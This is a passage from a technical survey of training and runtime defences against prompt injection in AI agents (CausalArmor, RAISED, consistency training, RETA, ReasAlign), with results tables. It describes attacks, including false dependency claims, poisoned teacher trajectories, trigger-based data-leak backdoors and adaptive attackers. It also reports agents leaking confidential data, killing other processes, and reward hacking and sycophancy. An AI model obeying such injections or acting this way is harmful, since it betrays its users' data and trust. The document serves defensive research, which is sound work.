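Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the false claims better than it resisted the standard attack. But the standard attack had almost stopped working on Claude 4 Sonnet, while one of the false claims, apparently the invented error, succeeded in nearly a fifth of cases.

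CausalArmor is a guard that works while the agent is running, and involves no training. When the agent proposes an action with serious side effects, such as a payment or an email, the guard estimates what caused the proposal by leaving out one part of the context at a time. If $C$ is the full context and $Y$ the proposed action, the influence of part $X$ is

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

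$C \setminus X$ is the context without $X$. A large value means that the action becomes much less likely when $X$ is missing. The guard estimates these probabilities with a smaller model, because the probabilities from commercial models are usually unavailable. It then divides each influence by the length of the action.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent is about to forward the user's mail. The log probability of forwarding is −2 with the full context, −2.5 without the user's request and −12 without the page containing the stranger's comment. The request therefore has an influence of 0.5 and the page an influence of 10. By default, the guard flags any tool output with more influence than the user's request, so it flags the page.

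Another model then rewrites the flagged output to remove instructions and keep the facts relevant to the request. The guard also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the output, and the agent then chooses its action again.

Blanking the reasoning matters because an agent that has accepted a false dependency can keep acting on it after the false claim is removed. In one example, a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file from her landlord. The file contains a genuine rent increase and a false claim that the agent must make a payment to see the rest. After the guard removed the claim, the agent still made the payment because it had accepted the condition in its earlier reasoning. Across all models and attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.75% without the blanking and 0.29% with it.

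But the guard measures what caused an action, and a legitimate action can also be caused more by text the agent reads than by the user's request. Without the organisers' email, the agent can't know the code, so the email may well have more influence than the request. The guard could then flag a step that the registration needs. This wouldn't necessarily stop the registration, because the rewritten email might still include the code. Benign utility fell from 89.4% to 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 92.8% to 86.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the loss may come from flagging steps like this one.

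Kim and colleagues also accept that an attacker could in theory spread an attack across several tool outputs so that none stands out, but they think this would be hard to do in ordinary language.

These results do not show whether training on true dependencies protects a model against false ones. It might make the model more vulnerable to them, since it rewards the agent for acting on requirements it discovers along the way. A sensible remedy is to include both true and false dependencies in the training data, in nearly identical wording. Whoever builds the environment knows which requirements are real, but the agent also needs a way to find out, such as trying the next step without the claimed condition or checking the claim with the service that would impose it.

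### When the attacker makes the claim true

An attacker with enough control can make the user's task depend on his instructions without lying. Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, a security benchmark, in a simulated shop where the attacker reads the conversation and can rewrite or delete product records. He can remove information the agent needs, so the agent often can't finish the user's task without doing what he wants. Kim and colleagues don't report utility under attack for this test because it would be close to zero for every defence.

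An agent that judged perfectly whether the task needed each step would therefore follow the attacker's instructions. Without a defence, Gemini 3 Pro followed them in 88.9% of runs. CausalArmor reduced this to 3.7%, while benign utility fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%.

An instruction must therefore be authorised as well as relevant, as the example of the conference site that demands all the user's contacts shows. Dependent tasks give the model practice at recognising what a task needs, but to learn about authorisation it would also need tasks that it can't complete without exceeding its authority. The correct response to these is to stop and ask the user, which a check that rewards only completion would count as a failure. RAISED includes some tasks in which the agent must ask the user for a value it can't find, but asking for missing information is different from asking for permission.

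### What else the data might teach

Synthetic trajectories can also change a model in ways their maker didn't intend. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on sets of about 1,000 tool-use trajectories. In the adversarial set, the agent sometimes took harmful actions to finish its work, such as shutting down another agent's process or using resources without permission. Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash remove these actions to make a filtered set, and had Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write trajectories that were benign from the start.

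Dixit then tested the models on simulated scenarios from Anthropic in which an agent has an opportunity to leak confidential information.

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, an existing tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Benign from the start, written by Claude | 11.0% |
| Benign from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Adversarial, with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
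| Adversarial | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit infers that the intent behind the adversarial prompt left traces throughout the trajectories, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of calls, but the experiment doesn't identify them. Broad safety benchmarks got worse by similar amounts after every kind of training, so they wouldn't have shown which data was most harmful.

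None of this data contained prompt injections, and the study covers one model, one training method and one prompt per scenario. The models also showed no scheming in separate tests. Still, the benign trajectories are probably the best comparison for dependent-task data, and even training on those raised leaking to two or three times the baseline. This is direct evidence against assuming that the data teaches nothing else.

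RAISED partly addresses this concern, because the model being defended generates and solves its own tasks. The model writes the injections afterwards, in separate calls, and they appear only in tool outputs, which the student reads but doesn't learn to produce. An adversarial prompt therefore has little chance to influence the actions the student imitates. This seems a good reason to expect less of the effect Dixit found, but nobody seems to have run Dixit's scenarios on a model trained this way. The reasoning also applies less to methods that train on another model's text, such as Wang and colleagues' method, which trains agents on reasoning written by Claude.

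Outsiders can also corrupt the data. Developers often let a strong teacher agent work with real websites and tools, record its trajectories and fine-tune a smaller student on them. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who plants injections where the teacher will find them. When the teacher obeys an injection, its mistake becomes a training example, so the attacker doesn't need access to the dataset.

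| Benchmark | Poisoned share of data | Student obeys the same injection, before → after training | Student completes its task, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench (customer service) | 5% | 17% → 100% | 22.6% → 43.8% |
| WebArena (websites) | 2.3% | 41% → 91.7% | 0.6% → 16.3% |

A developer who looked only at task success would conclude that the training had worked. Screening the data didn't solve the problem either. The best of four guard models caught 69.3% of the poisoned web examples, but the highest rate for the poisoned customer-service examples was 20.8%, from a model that also flagged half of the clean data. The examples that screening missed could easily be enough for an attack to succeed. When Boisvert and colleagues inserted poisoned trajectories directly into about 4,000 customer-service examples, 40 had no effect, but 100 produced an attack success rate of 97%.

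Generating tasks in a closed sandbox keeps such attackers out, and solving each task before inserting any injection ensures that the agent has no injected instructions to obey while its actions are recorded. Checking that the agent made only the changes the user asked for is also useful, because an agent can complete the task and still leak the user's data.

These precautions don't help if the starting model is already compromised. Boisvert and colleagues trained models to leak data whenever a harmless-looking piece of text appeared, then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Self-distillation copies the starting model's behaviour on clean inputs, so it would probably preserve this flaw too.

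## RAISED: training on dependent tool calls with and without injections

RAISED, which Dhouib and colleagues published in October 2026, combines dependent tasks and inserted injections in one pipeline. The model being defended writes its own tasks, solves them, and then writes injections for some of the tool outputs it received. A copy of the model (the student) learns to make the same predictions with the injections present as the unchanged original (the teacher) makes without them.

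### Writing and solving the tasks

The model first writes a small executable environment. It includes a stored state (such as an inbox and a calendar), three to six Python functions that serve as tools for reading or changing the state, a user request, and a program that checks whether the agent has fulfilled the request. The request gives only the end goal. The prompt specifies tasks that typically need three to eight tool calls, with later calls depending on the results of earlier ones.

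The pipeline has no explicit dependency graph. The prompt instructs the model to use one or more of the structures below and lets it choose the setting, tools and records. The conference examples are invented.

| Structure | Where the dependency lies | How often requested | Conference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaced guidance | A tool output reveals a required step that the request leaves out | 40% | The site says it has emailed a code |
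| Recovery or completion | A failed or partial step shows how to continue | 40% | An error message says where to get a new code |
| Follow-through | An action seems to finish the task but returns a provisional result | 35% | The site holds the place until the agent confirms it |
| Read and report | The answer combines several tool outputs, and the agent changes nothing | 25% | Find the cheapest ticket that covers both workshops |
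| Missing value | The agent can't find one value anywhere and must ask the user | 25% | The form needs her membership number |
| Derived value | The agent must calculate a number from earlier outputs | 15% | Pay for the ticket and the dinner together |

One task can have several structures. Some structures pass the later checks more often than others, so Dhouib and colleagues ran 50 trial generations of each structure with each model and set the percentages to keep the final mix fairly even. In 30% of the surfaced-guidance cases, the prompt also includes a request for guidance worded like an injection.

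Next, a fresh call to the same model attempts the task, and its tool calls run against the stored state. For a task that changes something, the pipeline keeps the trajectory only if the success check fails on the starting state and passes on the final one. If the user only wants information, the check examines the answer. Further checks confirm that the task has the dependency specified in the prompt. For example, the pipeline independently recalculates a derived value. These checks go further than Agent-World's test for consistent answers, but Dhouib and colleagues don't report hiding an earlier output to see whether the agent could finish without it.

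Generation continues until 10,000 trajectories have passed for each model. Every one of these tasks is therefore something the model could already do.

### Writing the injections

The model writes the injections only after it has solved the task. In one step, it produces an attacker goal that suits the scenario, along with any extra tools the attack needs. The clean and injected versions both list these tools, so the student can't recognise an attacked task by its tool list. In another step, the model writes the injection text and decides where to put it in the tool output, either inside an existing field or before or after the original content. Some injections sound like a person and others like a system notice.

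The writer receives the tool output, the attacker's goal, the available tools and any injections already in the trajectory, but not the user's request or the solution. Dhouib and colleagues impose this limit to match their threat model, in which the attacker controls only some tool outputs. A real attacker can often guess the request, though.

### Matching the clean prediction

For one trajectory, the loss is

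$$\sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big)$$

and training minimises its average over all trajectories. The sum covers the positions $i$ of the tokens that the model wrote, as opposed to those it read. At position $i$, $h_i$ is all the preceding text in the clean version, and $\tilde{h}_i$ is the same text with the injections added. The teacher's probabilities for the next token, $q_i$, always come from the clean text. The student's probabilities are $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, and $h'_i$ is whichever version the student reads. Dhouib and colleagues set the share of injected examples to one half.

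The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The sum runs over the possible next tokens $v$. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and large when the student assigns a low probability to a token that has a high probability under the teacher.

Suppose the agent has submitted the conference form, and the resulting page mentions the emailed code. The agent is about to name its next tool. For simplicity, there are only three candidate tools, and each tool's name is one token. All the numbers are invented.

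| Next tool | Teacher, clean page | Untrained student, page with the stranger's comment | A student that ignores all guidance in tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Add the calendar entry | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Forward the mail | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

On the clean page, the untrained student is identical to the teacher, so the divergence is zero. On the page with the comment, it is

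$$0.90 \log\tfrac{0.90}{0.50} + 0.08 \log\tfrac{0.08}{0.05} + 0.02 \log\tfrac{0.02}{0.45} \approx 0.50$$

If training moves the student's probabilities on this page to 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07, the divergence drops to about 0.03.

The student in the last column has learned to distrust tool outputs. It rarely forwards the mail, but it usually skips the inbox and goes straight to the calendar. Its divergence is about 0.83 on both pages, so in this example the loss penalises distrust even more than the untrained student's tendency to follow the comment. The loss is lowest when the student uses the organisers' message exactly as the teacher does and the comment doesn't affect its behaviour.

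This works only if some clean trajectories require the agent to act on guidance from a tool output, since otherwise training would do little to penalize the student for distrusting such guidance.

Storing the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary would take a lot of space, so Dhouib and colleagues keep the 256 most likely tokens at each position and combine the rest into one remainder, whose probability is usually around 0.00001. The stored probabilities take up about 15 GB per model.

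### Drift on ordinary questions

Training a model to resist injections can also change its answers when there is no injection. To measure this drift, Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B on the same 5,000 injected trajectories with three objectives. They took 500 general-knowledge, science and arithmetic questions that the original model had answered correctly, fed those answers to each trained model one token at a time, and compared its next-token probabilities with the original model's.

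| Objective | Forward KL, 5,000 examples | Reverse KL, 5,000 examples | Forward KL, 10,000 examples | Reverse KL, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.0609 | 0.0773 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.0370 | 0.0402 |
| Self-distillation | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

Forward KL weights each disagreement by the original model's probabilities, and reverse KL weights it by the trained model's. After 5,000 examples, the self-distilled model had drifted from the original 44 times less than the supervised fine-tuned model by forward KL and 55 times less by reverse KL. Its most likely next token matched the original model's at 99.3% of positions.

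Supervised fine-tuning causes drift because it pushes the target token's probability towards 1, whatever the original model thought of the alternatives. In the conference example, it would push "search the inbox" well past 0.90. DPO has a different problem. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, meaning the directions in which to move the weights to make each one more likely. To a first approximation, a small training step of size $\alpha$ changes the two log probabilities by

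$$\alpha\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $g_w \cdot g_l = 2$ and $\|g_l\|^2 = 5$. The log-probability of the preferred response then falls by $\alpha$, and that of the rejected response falls by $3\alpha$. The gap between them widens, which is the aim of DPO, but the preferred response becomes less likely, and its lost probability goes to responses that neither model was meant to give.

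Self-distillation has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it minimises forward KL during training, though on different text. Dhouib and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that drift makes an agent worse at its tasks.

### Results on three models

For the main comparison, Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and Qwen3.8-27B, each on 10,000 tasks it had generated. They also applied Meta-SecAlign's recipe. They averaged the results for trained models over three training runs.

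| Model | Training | AgentDojo: benign utility / under attack / ASR | AgentDyn: benign utility / under attack / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 84.5 / 64.0 / 39.5% | 61.7 / 55.5 / 53.4% |
| Gemma | Meta-SecAlign | 77.3 / 74.8 / 1.1% | 45.6 / 46.2 / 1.0% |
| Gemma | RAISED | 83.5 / 80.5 / 1.0% | 60.0 / 55.5 / 1.6% |
| Nemotron | None | 48.5 / 39.9 / 11.7% | 25.0 / 19.6 / 17.6% |
| Nemotron | Meta-SecAlign | 50.2 / 47.7 / 4.0% | 22.2 / 20.7 / 7.8% |
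| Nemotron | RAISED | 50.2 / 46.4 / 0.5% | 25.0 / 25.4 / 1.9% |
| Qwen | None | 88.7 / 80.0 / 5.8% | 66.7 / 64.8 / 4.2% |
| Qwen | Meta-SecAlign | 88.7 / 84.2 / 1.9% | 70.0 / 67.0 / 1.5% |
| Qwen | RAISED | 87.3 / 84.1 / 0.9% | 68.3 / 65.1 / 0.1% |

Gemma lost one point of benign utility on AgentDojo, or about one task out of 97. Its utility under attack rose by 16.5 points on the same benchmark. On AgentDyn, its utility under attack stayed the same, probably because the untrained agent had often completed both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run.

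Nemotron's ASR fell from 26.7% to 3.5% on one of InjecAgent's two sets of cases and from 33.7% to 1.0% on the other. Gemma and Qwen had so little room for improvement on that benchmark that we can learn almost nothing about the training from their results.

RAISED is least convincing on Qwen. Spotlighting, a defence that requires no training, puts markers around each tool output and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. On AgentDojo, it gave Qwen the same ASR as RAISED, 0.9%, and a higher benign utility, 89.7%. On AgentDyn, Qwen with spotlighting had an ASR of 0.5% and a benign utility of 73.3%. Spotlighting failed on Gemma, whose ASR on AgentDojo rose slightly to 43.9%. Training therefore seems most useful for models that don't reliably obey such a prompt.

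The comparison with Meta-SecAlign depends on when training stops. Dhouib and colleagues trained with Meta-SecAlign for 313 steps, about half as many as with RAISED, because longer training damaged the models. When they doubled the steps for Nemotron, its ASR on AgentDojo dropped from 4.0% to 0.7%, close to the result for RAISED, but its score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Nemotron scored 67.8% on those problems before any training and 66.2% after training with RAISED.

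RAISED otherwise had little effect on general ability. Scores on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming stayed close to the original models'. On five benchmarks of ordinary tool use, the largest drop was from 46.2% to 42.7%, for Nemotron on ToolTalk, which tests multi-turn conversations, and the largest gain was from 55.9% to 61.5%, for Gemma on WorkBench, a set of office tasks.

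Dhouib and colleagues suggest that Gemma improved on WorkBench because it had practised tasks with many dependent steps, though they don't claim to have shown this. Their results also give a reason to doubt it, since Meta-SecAlign's recipe raised the same score further, to 66.0%, with training data that had no tools or dependent steps. This result also shows that a model can drift further from its original behaviour and still do better at some tasks.

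### Which part of RAISED does the work

Dhouib and colleagues ran ablations on Gemma to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the objective. They used Glaive, an existing set of function-calling trajectories, for comparison.

| Data | Objective | AgentDojo: benign utility / ASR | AgentDyn: benign utility / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaive | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2 / 0.5% | 17.5 / 1.5% |
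| Glaive | DPO | 79.1 / 1.8% | 48.6 / 2.3% |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1 / 1.1% | 55.5 / 2.1% |
| Self-written | DPO | 82.2 / 1.0% | 55.6 / 1.6% |
| Self-written, without the structures | Self-distillation | 80.8 / not reported | 56.7 / not reported |
| Self-written | Self-distillation | 83.5 / 1.0% | 60.0 / 1.6% |

On AgentDojo, the choice of data matters more than the choice between DPO and self-distillation. Moving from Glaive to self-written tasks adds 3.1 points of benign utility with DPO and 3.4 with self-distillation. Replacing DPO with self-distillation adds 1.0 points on Glaive and 1.3 on self-written tasks. On AgentDyn, the two changes matter about equally, each adding 4 to 7 points.

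Most of the benefit of the self-written data comes from the requested structures. Without them, self-written tasks beat Glaive by only 0.7 points on AgentDojo and 1.2 on AgentDyn. The structures' effect on AgentDojo is fairly clear, but on AgentDyn the results of individual training runs vary by more than 2 points, so the gain there could be partly noise.

The ablation switches off all six structures at once, so it can't show whether, for example, surfaced guidance matters more than derived values. Someone with a limited budget would want to know which structure to build first.

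### Consistency training

RAISED is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant addition as if the addition weren't there. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions, one of which was bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method by other researchers. In BCT, the model answers a clean prompt and then learns by supervised fine-tuning to give the same answer when the prompt contains the addition. RAISED is close to BCT, but its student copies the teacher's probabilities for many tokens rather than one written answer.

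The other version, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model's internal calculations. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\| h_\theta(\tilde{p})[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(p)[\ell,t] \big\|^2$$

where $p$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde{p}$ is the prompt with the addition, and $h[\ell,t]$ is the list of numbers that the model holds at layer $\ell$ for token $t$. The original weights are $\theta_0$. The sum covers only the tokens that end both prompts, because Irpan and colleagues found that training on every position was unstable.

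Both methods were about equally effective at reducing sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's wrong answer. BCT was much better against jailbreaks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But after BCT, the model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 88.3% after ACT.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied both methods to prompt injection. The tokens shared by the two prompts are usually about six markers at the start of the model's turn, so ACT operates just before the model begins to reason. The researchers trained five reasoning models on 500 injected and 500 ordinary examples, then tested them with static attacks and with an adaptive attacker trained separately against each model. The adaptive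 attacker counted as successful if any of eight attempts worked.

| Model and attack | No training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, static | 64.8% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, adaptive | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, static | 80.3% | 39.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, adaptive | 100% | 37.0% | 57.4% |

ACT resisted the adaptive attacker better than BCT on every model except Phi-4-reasoning. Neither method protected Gemma-4-E4B, where the attacker succeeded on at least 96% of examples. These were single-turn tests without tools, and Shah and colleagues say nobody had yet tested consistency training directly on agents.

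RAISED has now provided a test on agents, although only with static attacks. It never trains the student on internal states, but it still reduced how much injections altered them. Dhouib and colleagues measured this in Gemma on 88 pairs of clean and injected AgentDojo contexts. At the layer where the effect peaked, the relative change was 0.45 in the original model, 0.29 after Meta-SecAlign's recipe and 0.23 after RAISED. Irpan and colleagues had found that BCT did the opposite, moving the internal states for paired prompts further apart. They were studying sycophancy in a different model, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

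### Static attacks and stored trajectories

Qwen3-8B's results with BCT show that a low ASR against static attacks can be a poor guide to ASR against adaptive ones. Dhouib and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. They tried an automated adaptive attacker that learns from its successful attacks, but in most configurations it had none to learn from. They rightly do not treat this failure as evidence that RAISED is robust.

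RAISED may be particularly vulnerable to an adaptive attack that gets the student to take one wrong step. The student always trains along the trajectory that the teacher completed on clean text, so it never trains from a position where it has already begun to obey an attacker.

In *SecOPD* (2026), the student instead writes its own response to the injected text, and the frozen teacher scores those tokens as if it had read the clean text. This corrects the student at the point where it starts to obey the injection. Each training example is a single instruction with some data attached, so the method does not train on dependent tasks. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) applies the same idea to injections in images and other media, erasing the injected part to make the teacher's clean version.

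*SecPO* (2026) trains a model towards a prediction of how an ideal model would respond to the injected text. It also uses adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacks aimed at it. The most successful of three adaptive attacks had an ASR of 13.3% against the resulting model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The design of RAISED does not seem to rule out combining its tasks with either approach, but nobody has reported doing so.

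### When the teacher is wrong

With this method, the student can at best match the teacher's behaviour on clean text. Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge that if the teacher picks the wrong tool or makes up a fact, the student learns to do the same, with or without an injection. The success check removes trajectories that fail the task, but the model wrote that check too, and an agent can pass it while doing something the user wouldn't want.

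Irpan and colleagues warned that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe, and used only prompts that the model already handled safely. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to 108 models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. The training usually reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intended), but it usually made sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that come and go with small changes to the prompt, and strengthens those that are stable.

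Their experiments didn't include agents or prompt injections, but a stable fault is easy to imagine in the conference case. Suppose the original model always grants a website access to the user's contacts on request. It then completes the registration and passes a check that looks only for a confirmed place. The student learns to share the user's contacts as reliably on a page with a stranger's comment as on a clean one.

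## Training the model to reason about the user's task before acting

RAISED trains the student to act as if the injection weren't there, but doesn't require it to explain why it follows one instruction and ignores another. Other methods train the model to write, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request. Task Shield instead uses a separate model to watch the agent and make this check.

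In the conference case, the agent has submitted the form and read the page that came back. Before its next tool call, it might write:

> The user wants me to register her and add the conference to her calendar. According to this page, her registration isn't complete until I enter a code that the organisers have emailed, so I'll search her inbox for it. A comment on the page contains an instruction to forward her mail to someone. She didn't ask for that and the registration doesn't need it, so I won't do it. The same goes for the notice about her profile picture.

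The case for this approach is that an attacker can reword his instruction as often as he likes but can't change the user's request. A model that has learned what attacks look like may miss a new wording, whereas a model that starts from the request has something stable to compare each action with. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, built a method called RETA on this idea. (They are a different group from the He and colleagues who made MobileWeave.)

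### What the action has to follow from

At every step, RETA's reasoning must point out anything in the latest tool output meant to divert the agent from the user's task. It must also show that the planned tool calls follow from that task, independently of any directive in the tool outputs.

Read literally, the second condition rules out looking up the code, because the user's request doesn't mention one and the agent searches the inbox only because of an instruction on the page. A strict judge would therefore mark down the only reasoning that gets the user registered. A more lenient judge could accept that a request to register includes whatever steps registering requires, as the invented check above assumes. RETA's training tasks favor the lenient reading, since they come from AgentDyn, where some tasks require the agent to follow instructions from third parties.

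InstruCoT, the method in *Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026), has the model compare instructions with the system prompt instead. The model first lists every instruction in its context without judging any, so that it doesn't overlook one that doesn't look like a familiar attack. It then says whether the system prompt forbids each one, gives a reason, and decides which to follow. This suits a chatbot with a narrow job, but the conference agent's system prompt might say only that it helps with email and calendars, and forwarding mail is well within that role.

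In *ReasAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model analyses the user's request, looks for instructions in the data that conflict with it, and continues the task. The code is fine by this standard because it doesn't conflict with registering.

One of their examples shows a limit of such reasoning. A user says that Alice has emailed her and asks the model to complete the tasks in the email. The email requests an outreach message based on a CV, and also requests that the message include a disclosure that a language model wrote it. Meta-SecAlign's model replied that it couldn't see any tasks. ReasAlign wrote the message but left out the disclosure. Li and colleagues count the request for the disclosure as the injection, but it's hard to see why, since both requests came in the same email and the user didn't limit which tasks the model should complete.

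### Teaching the model to write the check

To create examples of good reasoning for a model to learn from, ReasAlign starts with questions about Wikipedia passages, inserts an instruction into each passage, and has GPT-4o-mini write the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini is given the injected text and the right answer, so it is unlikely to get either wrong. The inserted instructions include harmful and harmless ones, to keep the trained model from treating every injection as malicious. Llama-3.1-8B then learns to write the same kind of reasoning without being told where the injection is.

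Li and colleagues also train a judge on paired examples of reasoning, one that addresses the user's question and one that follows the injected instructions. When the trained model answers a question, it generates three candidates for each reasoning step, and the judge selects the best.

InstruCoT uses more varied data. GPT-4.1 writes the reasoning and the instructions, which cover three threat scenarios: diverting the model from its job, leaking private information and producing harmful content. The diverting instructions range from closely related to the model's job to unrelated, and the closely related ones are meant to teach a finer distinction. The instructions go into the user's message, outside data, both, or an otherwise empty context. Of the 74,810 examples, 32,457 contain no injection, which should discourage the model from refusing everything. Three reviewers checked samples and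 judged 99.7% of the verdicts on violations to be correct.

All three groups compared models trained with and without written reasoning:

| Method and test | ASR, trained without reasoning | ASR, trained with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RETA pilot, static attacks on AgentDojo | 19.6% | 4.19% |
| RETA pilot, one adaptive attack on AgentDojo | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| ReasAlign, CyberSecEval 2 | 21.8% | 3.6% |
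| ReasAlign, SEP (an instruction-following test) | 66.9% | 1.1% |
| InstruCoT, diversion attacks in the user's message | 46.5% | 8.5% |
| InstruCoT, diversion attacks in outside data | 39.9% | 6.6% |

In the RETA pilot on Qwen3-4B, reasoning also raised benign utility from 49.5% to 54.6%, still below the untrained model's 61.9%. The pilot's result on static injections is somewhat uncertain, because the same paper reports identical figures (4.19% ASR and 51.2% utility under attack) for a version apparently trained on varied attacks without this reasoning. One set may be a copying mistake. If both are right, training on varied attacks can work as well as reasoning against static injections. The adaptive result doesn't have this problem, but it covers only 40 cases, in which successful attacks fell from 16 to 11.

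ReasAlign's figures include the effect of its judge, which chooses among candidates at each step. With only one candidate per step, the attack success rate on SEP was 4.6%, so the reasoning accounts for nearly all of the drop from 66.9%.

The reasoning helped much less with aligned instructions. Many documents in CyberSecEval 2 contain instructions that the model needs. Under attack, ReasAlign completed 94.6% of the tasks there, compared with 78.2% for the untrained model and 56.4% for Meta-SecAlign. Li and colleagues' model trained without reasoning completed 92.7%. The percentages fit a test of about 55 cases, in which the difference between that model and ReasAlign would be a single case. Most of ReasAlign's advantage over Meta-SecAlign must therefore come from something else in the training, although Li and colleagues credit its ability to tell useful instructions from conflicting ones.

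Only the RETA pilot includes an adaptive attack. In Wang and colleagues' adaptive test, reasoning about the goal and the injection didn't help until the model also reasoned about its own bad proposals, so some forms of reasoning aren't enough.

There is also less evidence from agents. InstruCoT includes no agent test. ReasAlign's Llama model solved so few AgentDojo tasks that its results there mean little. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, ReasAlign's training cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 14.5% to 2.4%, compared with 8.1% for Meta-SecAlign. Benign utility fell from 27.4% to 24.9%.

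### Varied attacks and a three-part reward

RETA uses copied reasoning only as a starting point. The model then practises against attacks by reinforcement learning, and another model writes the attacks.

An attacker model rewarded only for success tends to repeat one trick. In an early experiment by He and colleagues, such a model's attacks mostly followed two patterns. Training a defender on them made it worse at resisting one unseen kind of attack, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

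RETA's attacker therefore earns a bonus for variety. A language model summarises the strategy behind each new injection, and a judge scores how well the strategies collected so far explain it. The less they explain it, the larger the bonus. Successful injections with new strategies then join the collection, so repeating them earns a smaller bonus.

To test the bonus, He and colleagues trained fresh defenders on attacks from five successive stages of the attacker's training and measured ASR on another kind of attack. Without the bonus, ASR rose from 20.0% at the first stage to 25.0% at the last, whereas with it, ASR fell from 50.0% to 20.0%. The decline is encouraging, but the final ASR with the bonus was only five points lower than without it, and no lower than the first-stage ASR without it.

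The defender learns the form of the reasoning from AgentDyn trajectories in which the untrained model finished the user's task but also obeyed the injection. The model rewrites these trajectories so that the agent finishes the task, rejects the injection and includes the check. He and colleagues chose such cases because an outright refusal would lose useful work.

Reinforcement learning then scores each completed trajectory $\tau$ on security, the user's task and reasoning. The security reward $r_{\text{sec}}$ is 1 if the agent did not complete the injected task and 0 if it did. The task reward $r_{\text{utl}}$ is 1 if it completed the user's task and 0 otherwise. The reasoning reward is an average over the agent's $L$ steps:

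$$r_{\text{CoT}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} j_t$$

Here $j_t$ is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether another model, Qwen3-14B, judges that the reasoning at step $t$ meets none, one or both of RETA's conditions. The rewards for security and the user's task have equal weight, and the reasoning reward has less. Training puts each reward on a common scale within a group of attempts before applying the weights.

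Suppose the weights are 1, 1 and 0.5, and leave out the rescaling. Four invented attempts at the conference task would score as follows:

| What the agent does | Security | Task | Reasoning | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the code and explains why it ignores the comment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Identifies the comment as an attack and abandons the registration | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Identifies the comment as an attack, registers her and forwards the mail anyway | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
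| Registers her and forwards the mail with no check | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

An agent can't get the top score by giving up.

He et al. trained on AgentDyn's shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. They then tested on AgentDojo, using six adaptive attacks and types of static attack they had left out of training.

| Model | Training | Benign utility | Static attacks: utility / ASR | Adaptive attacks: utility / ASR |
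|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 61.9% | 44.5% / 33.3% | 57.5% / 32.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Meta-SecAlign | 64.9% | 58.5% / 3.52% | 69.2% / 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | RETA | 60.8% | 59.2% / 2.90% | 55.8% / 2.92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.5% | 33.0% / 13.5% | 47.1% / 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 46.4% | 35.1% / 2.67% | 47.9% / 5.00% |
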